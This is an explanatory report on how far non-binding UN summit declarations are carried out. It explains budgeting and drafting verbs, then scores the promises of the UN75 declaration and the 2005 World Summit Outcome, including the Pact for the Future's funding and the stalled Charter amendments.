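# How far non-binding UN summit declarations are carried out, and what that implies for pledges on long-term risks

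## What a UN summit declaration is and who has to act on it

A United Nations summit declaration is a text in which heads of state or their representatives set out what their countries and the UN intend to do about a shared problem. They usually adopt it as a resolution of the General Assembly, where each of the 193 member states has one vote, but it does not legally bind any of them. Ministries, foundations, campaign groups and others who plan around a new declaration have to judge what it will have achieved in five or twenty years. This is easier to do one promise at a time, because a declaration may hold dozens of promises, addressed to different people and with very different prospects. Promises can also be kept to different degrees. The Assembly may create a body that never gets any staff, or a well-staffed body may change nothing outside the UN.

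Some of the broadest declarations since 2000 are:

- **2000:** the Millennium Declaration, from which the UN drew the Millennium Development Goals, a set of targets on poverty, health and schooling.
- **2005:** the World Summit Outcome, in which leaders promised a Peacebuilding Commission and a Human Rights Council.
- **2012:** *The Future We Want*, from the Rio+20 conference on sustainable development, where governments promised a new forum to review progress.
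- **2020:** the declaration for the UN's 75th anniversary, known as UN75, with twelve broad commitments.
- **2024:** the Pact for the Future and its two annexes.

Leaders adopted the 2024 texts together at the Summit of the Future in New York on 22 September. The Pact has five chapters, on sustainable development, peace and security, science and digital cooperation, youth and future generations, and the reform of global governance. One annex, the Global Digital Compact, covers internet access, human rights online, data and artificial intelligence. The other, the Declaration on Future Generations, covers how governments should take account of people not yet born. Each text has a review clause, which sets a date for examining progress. The dates are 2027 for the Compact and 2028 for the Pact and the Declaration, according to *Revised estimates resulting from General Assembly resolution 79/1*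 (2024), a report by the Advisory Committee on Administrative and Budgetary Questions (ACABQ), an expert group that vets UN spending plans.

### How states agree on a text

The main negotiations start when the President of the General Assembly appoints co-facilitators, usually two ambassadors, who run the talks and write the drafts. Germany and Namibia did this for the Pact. They circulated a "zero draft", heard governments' views in informal meetings and issued a series of revisions. They also asked the Secretariat, the UN's permanent staff, for an informal view on which paragraphs would cost money, so they would know before settling the wording.

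Near the end of the talks, the co-facilitators may put the text under a silence procedure, sending it to all member states with a deadline. If nobody objects in time, the text counts as agreed. An objection "breaks the silence" and usually reopens the talks. Health Policy Watch's *Here is the ‘Final Text’ of UN Political Declaration on Pandemics* reports that the co-facilitators, Armenia and Rwanda, put a declaration on pandemics under silence on 28 July 2026. Leaders were due to approve it on 25 September at a high-level meeting, a General Assembly meeting of one or two days on a single subject. The United States and a few other states objected, and the declaration went back to the Assembly. Global Issues' *General Assembly adopts pandemic declaration, but not by consensus* (2026) reports that the Assembly adopted it on 12 October by 153 votes to 3, with Argentina, Israel and the United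 States against and 2 abstentions.

The co-facilitators had hoped for consensus, which means adoption without a vote because no state objects strongly enough to ask for one. Consensus is weaker than unanimity. On the day of the Pact's adoption, Russia proposed an amendment about non-interference in states' internal affairs. The Republic of Congo, speaking for the African states, responded with a motion not to vote on the amendment, and 143 countries supported that motion, according to ABC News' *At the UN, world leaders try to lay out a vision*. The Pact then passed without a vote, though Russia distanced itself from the agreement, as the German broadcaster DW reported. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Daily report for 22 September 2024* (2024) instead describes the 143 as votes against the amendment itself, with 7 states in favour and 15 abstaining. On either account, the 143 votes were not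 votes for the Pact, and no list exists of the states that would have voted for it.

A vote doesn't change a declaration's legal status, and probably matters more for showing where governments stand. The vote on the pandemic declaration, for example, showed that the largest contributor to the UN's budget opposed the text. When governments adopt a declaration by consensus, observers have to infer from speeches how strongly each government supports it.

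### What "non-binding" covers

The UN Charter allows the General Assembly to discuss and recommend, so the Assembly's resolutions do not oblige states to act. *Why Have Resolutions of the UN General Assembly*, published by E-International Relations, notes that critics have often dismissed the Assembly as a talking shop for this reason. By contrast, the World Health Organization's Pandemic Agreement is a treaty, meant to become international law for the countries that ratify it, though governments cannot sign it until negotiators finish an annex on sharing samples of dangerous pathogens. In the October declaration, states "welcome" the agreement, but this does not bind them to it.

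The Assembly has much more authority within the UN itself. It can give the Secretary-General tasks, set up new bodies and decide the budget. In late 2024, for example, delegates reviewed the cost of a proposed 21-member scientific panel on the effects of nuclear war, according to a United Nations meeting summary. Once the Assembly adopts a proposal of that kind, the Secretary-General has to organise the panel, although no government has to accept its findings. The term "non-binding" therefore suits leaders' promises about their own countries' conduct but is rather misleading for their promises about what the UN itself will do.

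### From a sentence to a budget line

Whether a promise about the UN's machinery gets any money depends first on its wording. In the UN Programme Planning and Budget Division's *Overview of Programme Budget Implications process for the Main Committees* (2022), the UN's budget office sets two conditions. The sentence must give the UN a binding instruction, with a verb such as "decides" or "requests", and the work must be new or larger than before. Only when both conditions hold does the office normally expect extra costs, though it still judges case by case. Its own examples show how much hangs on a verb:

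| Wording | Binding instruction? | New work? | Extra cost expected? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Invites to explore" | No | No | No |
| "Decides to maintain" | Yes | No | No |
| "Invites a new report" | No | Yes | No |
| "Requests a new report" | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Much of a typical declaration fails this test. In the United Nations' *PPPR Political Declaration Final Text for Silence Procedure* (2026), the draft that Armenia and Rwanda put under silence procedure, the first eight numbered paragraphs open with "welcome", "recall", "recognize", "reaffirm" or an expression of concern, and none of them gives anyone a task.

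The Assembly follows a fixed procedure for parts of a declaration that cost money to carry out. Rule 153 of its rules of procedure, printed in the United Nations' *Administrative and Budgetary Committee (Fifth Committee)*, bars a vote on a resolution with expected costs until the Fifth Committee has had a chance to state how the resolution would affect the budget. The Fifth Committee handles the UN's finances and includes all member states. The Secretary-General's staff estimate the cost, the Advisory Committee on Administrative and Budgetary Questions recommends how much to grant, the Fifth Committee negotiates, and the full Assembly makes the final decision. Sometimes a later resolution provides the money or fills in details that the declaration left open.

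The Pact followed a looser version of this process. On 21 September 2024, the day before adoption, the Secretariat told member states that 16 paragraphs would need resources: ten in the Pact, five in the Compact and one in the Declaration on Future Generations. Detailed figures followed almost seven weeks later.

Paragraph 72 of the Compact illustrates the whole process. It asked the Secretary-General to propose a UN office for digital technology that would build on the small office of his technology envoy. He proposed 16 posts on the regular budget, of which six already existed and were funded by donations and ten would be new. ACABQ supported the six but advised against the ten new ones "at this stage", partly because it wanted a clearer account of what a dozen other UN bodies were already doing in the field. The Fifth Committee followed that advice, so the office got six of the 16 regular-budget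 posts. CADE's *UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies established* records that the Assembly took the decision that created the office on 24 December 2024, three months after the summit.

The rest of the Pact fared similarly. The Secretary-General requested $8.5 million and 33 new posts for 2025, according to the United Nations' *Fifth Committee Delegates Support Proposed Funding to Implement Pact for Future*. The Fifth Committee approved $2.9 million and seven new posts, according to the United Nations' *Fifth Committee Approves $3.72 Billion Budget for 2025*. That is about a third of the money requested and less than 0.1 per cent of the UN's regular budget for the year. The request included nothing for the Declaration on Future Generations, because the full sum was split between the Pact ($5.2 million) and the Compact ($3.3 million). The only paragraph of the Declaration with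 a cost attached appears to be the one that calls the 2028 review meeting.

Opponents of a text that has already passed can also try to block its funding at the budget stage. During the same December session, Russia asked the Fifth Committee to refuse money for nine resolutions that the Human Rights Council had passed. Russia lost the vote 79 to 15, with 52 abstentions, but the European Union's delegate warned afterwards against "selectively defunding specific mandates".

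### Who pays

The UN is funded by assessed and voluntary contributions. Every member must pay assessed contributions, on a scale that the Assembly renews every three years. The United States' share of the regular budget is 22 per cent and China's is 20 per cent, according to The Hitavada's *‘UN risks going broke by Aug end’* (2026). Voluntary contributions are what states, foundations and others choose to give, often for a named purpose. The technology envoy's office relied on voluntary contributions. ACABQ counted $5.3 million from nine sources between January 2021 and November 2024, more than 60 per cent of it from the European Union and one American foundation. An office funded this way can shrink as soon as one or two donors lose interest, so moving even six posts to the regular budget gave it useful protection.

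Budget approval meant less than it would have ten years earlier, because an approved budget only permits spending and members still have to pay in the cash. On 1 July 2026, when 119 of the 193 members had paid, the UN's controller, Chandramouli Ramanathan, said that the regular budget had no cash beyond August (Xinhua, *UN reform of budget rule is not a fix*, 2026). By October members owed $1.46 billion, more than 40 per cent of a year's regular budget (Bhardwaj, *India flags UN financial crisis as budget arrears hit $1.46 billion*, 2026). That month the Secretary-General told the Fifth Committee that the Secretariat had lost 3,116 posts, and reminded members that the Charter requires them to pay in full and on time (Global Issues, *'Need for UN has never been greater,' UN chief says*, 2026).

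Paying dues is a binding legal duty, unlike nearly everything in a declaration, yet governments still neglect it on a large scale. We should therefore be cautious about assuming that promises fail mainly because no court can enforce them. The shortage of money also holds up particular promises. The United Nations progress page for the Pact lists the appointment of a Special Envoy for Future Generations as on hold, partly because of the UN's finances.

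### Departments and ministries

Once a UN department has the money, it still has to hire people and do the work, which takes time. The Secretary-General wanted 22 of the 33 new posts to go to the Department of Political and Peacebuilding Affairs, which had 29 existing posts vacant at the end of October 2024. ACABQ encouraged the department to fill the vacant posts as soon as possible.

Most of what leaders promise never goes through this process. Annalena Baerbock, President of the General Assembly, told a briefing in February 2026 that the majority of the Pact's commitments rest with member states, according to IISD, a research institute that reports on UN meetings. Someone in a national ministry has to turn such a commitment into a law, a plan or a line in the national budget, a step diplomats call "domestication". The Fifth Committee has no say in whether that happens. A promise can fail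 at this step without anyone deciding against it, because the foreign ministry that negotiated the text may never persuade the finance or health ministry to take it up.

It is also harder to see what happens at this stage. The UN has set up a tracking system with a public dashboard for the Pact, but it monitors the actions that the UN itself leads. For the rest, outsiders depend largely on what governments choose to report, and several states at the February briefing asked for better indicators and more transparent reporting. A reader who judged the Pact by the dashboard alone would probably be too optimistic, because the Secretary-General can instruct his own staff to carry out the actions it tracks.

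Governments also change. In December 2024 the United States' delegate in the Fifth Committee praised the Pact and its annexes as "very significant agreements" and urged colleagues not to defer the funding. Within two years, under another president, the United States was withholding UN dues, partly on ideological grounds, and voting against the declaration on pandemics. The governments in office in 2028 will be responsible for that year's reviews, and over twenty years responsibility for most promises will pass to several governments that had no part in making them.

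## Splitting a declaration into promises that can be checked: the UN75 declaration

Judging a declaration promise by promise means first splitting the text into separate promises and sorting them by kind and by verb, then deciding how much has to happen before a promise counts as kept. The declaration for the UN's 75th anniversary is a good text to practise on because it has only 21 paragraphs, it is old enough to have a track record, and most of its sentences are hard to check.

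### Sorting by kind

Analysts at the University of Toronto have split summit texts this way since 1996, mostly for the G7 and G20 groups of large economies. Their rulebook, the Global Governance Program's *Compliance Coding Manual for International Institutional Commitments* (2026), counts a sentence as a commitment only if the leaders agreed to it collectively and it is discrete, precise, politically binding and about the future. "Peace" and "prosperity" are usually too vague on their own, but "growth" is specific enough because economists measure it by gross domestic product. The word "and" generally splits a sentence into two commitments, while "or" does not.

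In the manual's example, analysts count two commitments in a pledge to depend less on imported energy by conserving energy and developing alternative sources, because they can measure each separately. But under the manual's general rule, several measures serving one goal do not usually count separately, so two careful analysts could arrive at different totals. A claim that governments kept 70 per cent of their promises therefore means little without a list of the promises counted.

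Most promises in UN declarations belong to one of seven kinds:

| Kind of promise | Example | Who has to act |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Create or replace a body | The Human Rights Council, promised in 2005 | The General Assembly |
| Appoint someone | A Special Envoy for Future Generations | The Secretary-General |
| Reach a number by a date | The Millennium Development Goals | Governments, though much is outside their control |
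| Negotiate a treaty or amend the UN Charter | A larger Security Council | Negotiators, then national parliaments |
| Provide money | Paying UN dues on time | Finance ministries and parliaments |
| Uphold a principle | Respect for international law | Every government, indefinitely |
| Review progress | The 2028 meeting on the Declaration on Future Generations | The General Assembly |

Some kinds of promise are much harder to keep than others. The Assembly can create a body with a single vote. Amending the Charter requires two thirds of the members to vote for the change and two thirds to ratify it, including all five permanent members of the Security Council, so states are unlikely to keep both kinds of promise equally often.

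### Sorting by verb

The verb shows who is given a task and how firmly. The United Nations' *Drafting Resolutions*, a guide for Model UN students, lists more than thirty common verbs alphabetically, without ranking them. A rough ranking follows from the Assembly's greater authority within the UN than outside it. Under the 2020 *Guidelines for United Nations Resolutions* from UNITAR, the UN's training institute, every resolution is a mandate, or instruction, for the Secretariat.

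1. **"Decide" and "request"** come first when the Assembly is instructing the UN itself. A "request" to a government is still only a recommendation.
2. **"Commit", "resolve", "pledge" and "agree"** express what governments intend to do themselves. "We will" belongs here too, although it sounds stronger than "request" in ordinary English.
3. **"Call upon", "urge", "invite" and "encourage"** pass the task to someone who is usually free to ignore it.
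4. **"Welcome" and "take note"** give nobody a task.

"Take note" caused enough confusion that the UN General Assembly ruled on its meaning. Under *Meaning of the terms “takes note of” and “notes”* (2001), both terms are neutral and express neither approval nor disapproval. Diplomats still read different meanings into them. UNITAR warns in its training slides that taking note of a whole report may be neutral, while taking note of one paragraph may convey disagreement.

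The Toronto ranking differs in one place. Its analysts sometimes accept "encourage" as a commitment but reject "urge" and usually reject "call on", probably because leaders can encourage something through their own policies, but urging is always aimed at others.

A single resolution can contain the whole range. In March 2026 the Assembly voted 168 to 4 for new rules on how it gives the UN work, according to the United Nations' *UN General Assembly adopts landmark resolution* (2026). In the resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Mandate creation, implementation and review for an efficient and effective United Nations* (2026), members "request" the Secretary-General to find, by the end of June 2026, reports that he could merge or write less often. They "commit" to drafting shorter and clearer mandates but set no date. They only "encourage" consideration of a review every three to five years.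 The request is the easiest of these to check, and probably the most likely to be met on time.

It is less clear whether a stronger verb makes governments act. Rapson and Kirton (2024), who study G7 and G20 promises, suggest that more binding language could create a shared sense of urgency. But they warn that outside factors largely determine how well members perform, and think the data may be more useful for predicting which members will fall short.

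### Choosing the level of success

A promise can succeed at the level of formal act, operation or effect.

A **formal act** means that the Assembly has passed the resolution, set up the body or appointed the person. The evidence is a dated document, so two people checking the same promise will nearly always agree. But this level requires very little. The UN's digital office met it with little more than a third of the regular-budget posts requested.

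**Operation** means that the body meets, has staff and money, and carries out its mandate. For a promise about national policy, the equivalent is a law in force or a programme with a budget. The evidence comes from staffing tables, accounts and records of work. Assessing it takes some judgement, since there is no agreed number of vacancies at which an office stops operating. A formal act doesn't guarantee operation. According to the United Nations' *Mandate implementation review* (2025), the Assembly ordered new activities "within existing resources" in more than 15 per cent of its 2024 resolutions, so the Secretariat got the work without extra money.

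**Effect** means that something in the world differs from what would have happened without the promise. Most people ultimately care about this level, but it is by far the hardest to establish because nobody can observe the world without the promise. An analyst can extend the earlier trend and see whether events departed from it, or compare countries that acted on the promise with countries that did not, as researchers have done for the Millennium Development Goals. The analyst can also look for records in which officials give the promise as their reason for acting.

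Consensus makes the comparison harder than usual because no states remain outside the declaration to compare with, and the governments that act on a promise tend to be those already inclined to. The UN's own records often don't help much either. The United Nations review found that about 60 per cent of UN entities lack key parts of a "results chain", the plans and measurements that connect money and activities to outcomes.

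The Toronto group uses a simpler scale, giving each member +1 for full compliance, 0 for work in progress and -1 for non-compliance (*Raising compliance with G20 commitments*). A +1 is good evidence that a government did what it had promised, but it is not, on its own, evidence that the government acted because of the summit.

Operation is probably the most useful level for someone planning around a declaration. It excludes bodies that exist only on paper, and it doesn't require establishing cause and effect, which is difficult. A funder who wants to know whether summits are worth influencing at all needs the effect level. In either case, it is important to choose the level before looking at the record, because the same promise can often count as a success at one level and a failure at another.

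### The twelve commitments of 2020

IISD reported that Qatar and Sweden led the negotiations on the UN75 declaration and that states settled the text by July 2020 through a silence procedure. The UN General Assembly adopted it without a vote on 21 September as resolution 75/1, *Declaration on the commemoration of the seventy-fifth anniversary of the United Nations* (2020). Its core is twelve paragraphs that each open with "We will". The table gives the kind of promise and the wording that comes closest to being checkable.

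| "We will ..." | Kind of promise | Nearest to a checkable sentence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| leave no one behind | Number by a date, borrowed from another text | Implement the 2030 Agenda "in full and on time" |
| protect our planet | Principle | Curb emissions in line with existing Paris Agreement commitments |
| promote peace and prevent conflicts | Principle | Support the Secretary-General's call for a global ceasefire |
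| abide by international law and ensure justice | Principle | Keep agreements already made |
| place women and girls at the centre | Principle | "Accelerate action" on gender equality |
| build trust | Principle | Address the root causes of inequalities |
| improve digital cooperation | Principle | Safe and affordable digital access for all, with no date |
| upgrade the United Nations | Charter amendment, but only talks about it | "Instil new life in the discussions" on Security Council reform |
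| ensure sustainable financing | Money | Pay assessed contributions "in full and on time" |
| boost partnerships | Principle | Make the UN "more inclusive" |
| listen to and work with youth | Principle | "Meaningful engagement" with young people |
| be prepared | Principle | Faster development of vaccines and fairer access to them |

Nine of the twelve are promises to uphold a principle or move in a general direction. Some of these classifications are debatable. For instance, the paragraph on the planet could be grouped with the one on the 2030 Agenda (the UN's development goals for that year), since it also relies on commitments in another text. But none of the twelve creates a body, appoints anyone or contains a new number. Perhaps two sentences pass easily under the Toronto rules, the one on the 2030 Agenda and the one on dues.

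The sentence on dues can be split further into two promises, to pay in full and to pay on time. A government that pays everything in December keeps the first and arguably breaks the second. The arrears of 2026 show that members collectively have kept neither. The result looks better when scored country by country, because a majority had paid by July, but what the UN can spend depends on the total paid. In March 2026 members promised again, in the UN General Assembly's resolution on mandates, to pay "on time, in full and without conditions". The Charter already required payment, so even perfect payment after 2020 would have been weak evidence that the declaration had an effect.

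### The one instruction with a date

Near the end of the declaration, the wording changes from "we will" to "we request". Leaders asked the Secretary-General to report before the Assembly's 75th session ended in September 2021, with recommendations "to advance our common agenda" and respond to current and future challenges. This request can be checked because it specifies who must report, what the report must contain and when it is due.

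IISD reports that António Guterres met the deadline, presenting the UN's *Our Common Agenda* on 10 September 2021. It contained 90 proposals and recommendations, according to IISD's *UNGA Adopts Way Forward on Proposals for Our Common Agenda*. One was a Summit of the Future, where states might agree on a Global Digital Compact and a Declaration on Future Generations. Others were a special envoy for future generations, a "Futures Lab" to improve the UN's long-term analysis, and an Emergency Platform that the UN would convene in complex global crises.

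The Assembly responded cautiously in November 2021. In *Follow-up to the report of the Secretary-General entitled "Our Common Agenda"* (UN General Assembly, 2021), it welcomed the "submission" of the report as a basis for further consideration, which committed members to none of the report's proposals. It also requested regular updates from Guterres and called on its President to start talks among governments. By September 2022 it had adopted a resolution on the arrangements for the summit, according to the Swiss foreign ministry's list of that session's resolutions (FDFA, 2022).

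Guterres had suggested holding the summit in the opening weeks of the 78th session, in September 2023. It took place a year later. Leaders adopted both the Compact and the Declaration there, but the envoy's appointment is on hold.

The 2020 instruction succeeded completely as a formal act. The operation level is an awkward fit for a report, because a report has no staff of its own. But Guterres supplied the recommendations leaders had asked for, and governments negotiated over them, so it seems fair to count the instruction as a success at this level too.

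The request's effect on the summit is less certain. The 2021 report and resolution both refer back to the 2020 request, but that doesn't show that the summit depended on it. Guterres could have proposed a summit without being asked, and leaders had already held large UN summits in 2000 and 2005. The request probably helped, because it let him present his ideas as an answer to the members rather than as his own project. His own choices seem to have mattered at least as much. Leaders had named no subject beyond present and future challenges, and another Secretary-General could have met the same deadline with a report that led to no further action.

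Most reports do not lead to a summit. According to the United Nations review, the Secretariat published more than 1,100 in 2024, and nearly 65 per cent of them had fewer than 2,000 downloads each. The review adds that downloads alone don't prove whether a report is useful. Based on UN75, it is reasonable to expect that a Secretary-General will deliver a report when leaders ask for one by a date, but not that a new set of global agreements will follow three years later. The 2020 declaration's effect so far has also been mostly inside the UN, as its main product was another round of declarations.

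### What became of the other commitments

In September 2023 the UN published a progress report, *Our Common Agenda* (2023), with a chart arranged under the declaration's twelve commitments. The chart lists Guterres's proposals, not the leaders' promises, and marks each as completed, in progress or under consideration. Under "ensure sustainable financing", for example, it covers a summit on the world economy, the trading system, new business models and the UN's budget process, but not whether members pay their dues.

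The progress report does record some formal acts. The Assembly had created a UN Youth Office, which the UN expected to have fully staffed by the end of 2023, and had recognised a human right to a clean and healthy environment. Both fit the spirit of the 2020 commitments on youth and the planet, though leaders had promised neither. These acts don't show whether young people have more influence, or whether emissions are lower than they would otherwise have been.

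In the paragraph on upgrading the UN, governments promised to put "new life" into the discussions on the Security Council, which any of them could claim to have done by giving a speech. They also promised to continue work to revitalise the General Assembly. In 2022 the co-chairs of the General Assembly's working group on that subject described revitalisation as a long-term process in which each resolution brings gradual progress, a description that fits almost any outcome.

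The goals of the 2030 Agenda are not due until 2030, although Guterres wrote in the 2021 United Nations report that the pandemic had pushed them even further off track. Commitments such as building trust have no agreed test, so the accurate entry for them is "cannot be checked" rather than "failed". A percentage score for the twelve commitments would therefore rest on two or three sentences, one of them about a deadline that hasn't arrived.

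### Common scoring errors

**Counting reports and meetings as results.** The UN General Assembly's *Updated inventory chart of General Assembly resolutions* (2022) lists the Assembly's promises about how it works. In some ways it is a model of how to split a text, with columns for each provision's wording, who is responsible and what has happened. But it classes all but two provisions as implemented or under way, including one that encourages states to seek gender balance among committee chairs. The only comment on that provision is "Ongoing provision", with no figure for how many chairs are women. The comments on another provision, about dialogue between diplomats and the Secretariat, are mostly a list of meeting dates.

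The error is easy to make because the UN produces so many things an assessor can count. It supported 27,000 meetings in 2024. According to IISD's *Secretary-General Briefs Member States on UN80 Initiative*, Guterres complained that reports and meetings seemed to have become "ends in themselves". A meeting is a result only if the promise was to hold one. The same caution applies to the UN's tracker for the 2024 texts.

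**The United Nations progress report includes trends that were already under way before the declaration.** It mentions at least 157 laws on gender equality that countries adopted or amended in 2022, but countries were passing such laws long before 2020, so the figure means little without numbers for earlier years. It also includes the UN's progress towards equal numbers of women and men on its staff by 2028, an existing goal to which Guterres "recommitted" in 2021. By the UN's own estimate, about 80 per cent of the proposals in *Our Common Agenda* drew on existing initiatives, so much of the later progress might have happened anyway.

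Scoring a declaration too early can make the score too low or too high. An assessor who looked at UN75 in late 2021 would have found a report delivered on time and a polite resolution, and could not have known that a summit would follow. At the 2005 World Summit, leaders called for a review of all UN mandates more than five years old, and the Secretary-General opened it with a report in 2006. The promise must have looked on its way to being kept. Almost twenty years later, the United Nations conceded in its review that the exercise had not produced the intended results and that the problems it identified had got worse. The Assembly is now trying again, through a working group that has until 30 April 2027 to finish.

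## The 2005 World Summit, scored promise by promise

The abandoned review of old mandates was one of many promises in the *2005 World Summit Outcome* (2005), which has 178 numbered paragraphs on development, security, human rights and the UN itself. The UN General Assembly adopted it without a vote on 16 September 2005, so it has had more than twenty years to take effect.

Most of the paragraphs reaffirm, recognise or welcome something, so they can't be scored. Martens (2005), in *The Development Agenda after the 2005 Millennium+5 Summit*, found hardly any new decisions on development and few clear deadlines anywhere in the text. Some promises with dates are also unclear. Leaders resolved to adopt national development strategies by 2006, but Martens could not tell whether this applied to rich countries, or how the new strategies would relate to the poverty plans many poor countries already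 had.

The table lists 17 promises specific enough to check. They are not a random sample, and the share kept among them is probably higher than for the whole text. For a numerical target, "operation" means that the target has been met, and for a treaty or Charter amendment, it means that the text is in force.

| Promise (paragraph) | Kind | Deadline | Formal act | Operation | Effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
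| Peacebuilding Commission (97–105) | Body | Start by 31 Dec 2005 | Yes | Yes, but started late | Disputed |
| Human Rights Council (157–160) | Body | Sept 2006 | Yes | Yes | Disputed |
| Ethics office (161d) | Body | Details by Sept 2006 | Yes | Yes | Unclear |
| Worldwide early warning for natural hazards (56f) | Body | None | No single founding act | Partly | Unclear |
| Better emergency fund (169) | Money | None | Yes | Yes | Likely |
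| Democracy Fund (136–137) | Money | None | Yes, before the summit | Yes | Unclear |
| Double the human rights office's regular budget (124) | Money | 2010 | Yes | Yes, roughly | Likely |
| Aid at 0.7% of national income (23b) | Number | 2015 | Not needed | No | Small at most |
| HIV treatment for all who need it (57d) | Number | 2010 | Not needed | Partly | Unclear |
| Comprehensive terrorism convention (83) | Treaty | Sept 2006 | No | No | None |
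| Protocol on the safety of UN personnel (167) | Treaty | Sept 2006 | Yes | Yes | Unclear |
| Disability rights convention (129) | Treaty | None | Yes | Yes | Probably small |
| Security Council reform (153) | Charter | "Early" | No | No | None |
| Delete the Trusteeship Council (176) | Charter | None | No | No | None |
| Delete the "enemy State" clauses (177) | Charter | None | No | No | Slight |
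| Review mandates older than five years (163b) | Review | End of 2006 | Begun | No | None |
| Responsibility to protect (138–139) | Principle | None | Yes | Sometimes | Disputed |

### Offices and funds

The UN was quick to set up its ethics office. In *Implementation of decisions from the 2005 World Summit Outcome* (United Nations, 25 October 2005), Secretary-General Kofi Annan expected to establish it by the end of that month. It opened two months late, on 1 January 2006, and still handles financial disclosure and whistleblower protection.

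Leaders mentioned the emergency fund only in a bullet point supporting "improving the Central Emergency Revolving Fund". At the time the fund could only lend money to UN agencies. In December 2005 the Assembly added grants and renamed it the Central Emergency Response Fund, which has since paid out billions of dollars. Donors would have given some of that money anyway, through other channels, but a standing fund can pay before an appeal has raised anything. The fund still depends on voluntary contributions. In 2016 the Assembly set an annual target of $1 billion, which donors missed every year through 2024.

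Leaders deserve less credit for the Democracy Fund, which would very likely have existed without the summit. Annan had already set it up in July 2005, and leaders "welcomed" it and invited governments to consider contributing. By late October, 15 countries had pledged $42.2 million. The fund went on to support hundreds of projects.

Leaders resolved to double the human rights office's regular budget over five years. The promise was unusually well made because it set an amount, a deadline and a source of money that the Assembly controls. The office's budget had roughly doubled by 2010–11, while the UN's overall regular budget grew much less. That gap is reasonable evidence that the promise had an effect.

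### Aid, HIV treatment and early warning

Leaders at the summit "welcomed" the timetables that "many developed countries" had set for raising aid to 0.5 per cent of national income by 2010 and 0.7 per cent by 2015, and urged the others to make an effort, though the summit is often remembered as endorsing the 0.7 per cent target itself. The European Union had agreed its timetable in June, before the summit. Martens warned that governments might reach their targets on paper by counting debt relief, especially for Iraq, as aid.

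As a group, the main donor countries missed their aid targets, giving about 0.32 per cent of national income in 2010 and 0.30 per cent in 2015, roughly the same as in 2005. Britain reached 0.7 per cent in 2013, the year it had chosen, but cut its aid to 0.5 per cent in 2021. France had aimed for 2012 and fell well short. The British case is some evidence that a national timetable can work when a government adopts it as its own, but not that the UN text helped.

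On HIV, leaders promised to come "as close as possible" to treatment for everyone who needed it by 2010. They clearly missed that deadline. At the end of that year, about 6.6 million people in low- and middle-income countries were on treatment, a little under half of those who needed it by the World Health Organization's standard. That was still about five times the 1.3 million on treatment in 2005. Much of the money for this expansion came from the Global Fund and the United States' own HIV programme, both of which predate the summit.

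The promise on early warning for natural hazards had no deadline. Less than a year after the Indian Ocean tsunami, leaders said they would "work expeditiously" towards a worldwide system. Many countries have since built or improved their own systems. But in 2022 António Guterres launched a new plan to cover everyone on Earth by the end of 2027, which would have been largely unnecessary if leaders had kept the 2005 promise.

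### Three treaties and three Charter amendments

Negotiators finished two of the three treaties. The Assembly adopted the protocol on the safety of UN personnel in December 2005 and the convention on disability rights a year later, and both are in force. Governments were already negotiating both texts before the summit and would probably have completed the disability convention without it.

The terrorism convention had also been under negotiation for years, but states disagreed about how to define terrorism. Egypt wanted any definition to exclude struggles against foreign occupation, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. Reform Bid Exposes Its Woes*, published as the summit opened. Leaders left the definition unsettled and stressed the need to "make every effort" to conclude the convention within a year.

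The same dispute continues. Prokerala's *UNGA again urges adoption of terrorism convention proposed by India* reports that on 1 July 2026 the Assembly again urged members to "make every effort" to adopt the convention. The United Nations' *Measures to eliminate international terrorism* records a recommendation for another working group in the Assembly's 81st session. In October India was still asking for early adoption, according to The New Indian Express' *India pushes early adoption of anti-terror convention, seeks accountability for Pahalgam attack* (2026).

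Leaders also wanted a counter-terrorism strategy "without delay". The Assembly approved one in 2006 because a strategy can condemn terrorism without defining it, which is hard to do in a treaty that sets out whom courts must prosecute or extradite.

None of the three Charter changes has been made, and the last Charter amendment took effect in 1973. On the Security Council, leaders supported "early reform" and asked the Assembly to review progress by the end of 2005. In December of that year, Stetten (2005), in *Better than it has been made out to be*, concluded that the opportunity for reform had probably passed. Negotiations were still under way twenty years later, when Fu (2025), in *Remarks by China's Permanent Representative to the UN Ambassador Fu Cong*, congratulated the latest pair of ambassadors appointed to chair them.

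The two deletions looked much easier. The Trusteeship Council, which supervised territories on their way to self-government, has had none to supervise since 1994. The "enemy State" clauses relaxed the Charter's limits on action against states that had fought the Allies in the Second World War. Ten years before the summit, the UN General Assembly had already said it intended to start deleting them at the "earliest appropriate future session". At the summit, leaders wrote that they "should" delete the Trusteeship chapter and, more firmly, that they "resolve" to delete the enemy clauses. Neither deletion has been made.

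The likely reason is that a minor Charter amendment needs the same ratifications as a major one. Governments that want a larger Security Council also have little reason to spend that effort on clauses everyone calls obsolete. The Trusteeship Council may even have a new use, since Guterres suggested in *Our Common Agenda* that it could act for future generations.

The clauses remain in place and have been used against Japan. In November 2025, during a dispute over Taiwan, China's embassy in Tokyo cited them in a social media post. According to CGTN (2025), the post said the war's victors had a right to take military measures against Japan without the Security Council's approval if it became aggressive again. Japan called the claim "totally unacceptable", according to Kyodo News' *China’s UN enemy-clause claim ‘unacceptable’*. In an exchange with Russia over Article 107, the Permanent Mission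 of Japan to the UN cited the 1995 and 2005 resolutions as proof that members regard the clause as obsolete. The promise has therefore been of some use to Japan even though it was not kept, but deleting the clauses would have settled the matter.

Some reformers now want to review the whole Charter at a conference under Article 109. The Stimson Center's *Negotiation Process-Design Is Key for Article 109 UN Charter Review* (2026) proposes ways to run one. A conference could overcome the habit of postponing small changes, but its results would need the same ratifications as any other Charter amendment.

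The review of old mandates failed even though it needed no ratification. Annan delivered his report on time, in March 2006, but governments had to do the rest. That spring, Security Council Report's *Council Responses to Tasks Established by the 2005 World Summit* recorded that the Assembly had begun a discussion, while the Council had not officially started on its own 865 active mandates. Cutting a mandate is probably harder than creating one, because some government wanted it and may still want it.

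### The responsibility to protect

In paragraphs 138 and 139, leaders addressed what should happen when a government commits mass atrocities against its own people or fails to stop them. The idea, known as the responsibility to protect (R2P), covers genocide, war crimes, ethnic cleansing and crimes against humanity. It came from an international commission that Canada set up after the Rwandan genocide and the Kosovo war.

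The wording weakens as the action becomes more drastic. Each state has the responsibility to protect its own population, and leaders added, "We accept that responsibility and will act in accordance with it." The international community "also has the responsibility" to help by diplomatic, humanitarian and other peaceful means. The passage on force does not use the word "responsibility". It says only that leaders are "prepared to take collective action", through the Security Council and "on a case-by-case basis", if peaceful means are inadequate and national authorities are "manifestly failing" to protect people.

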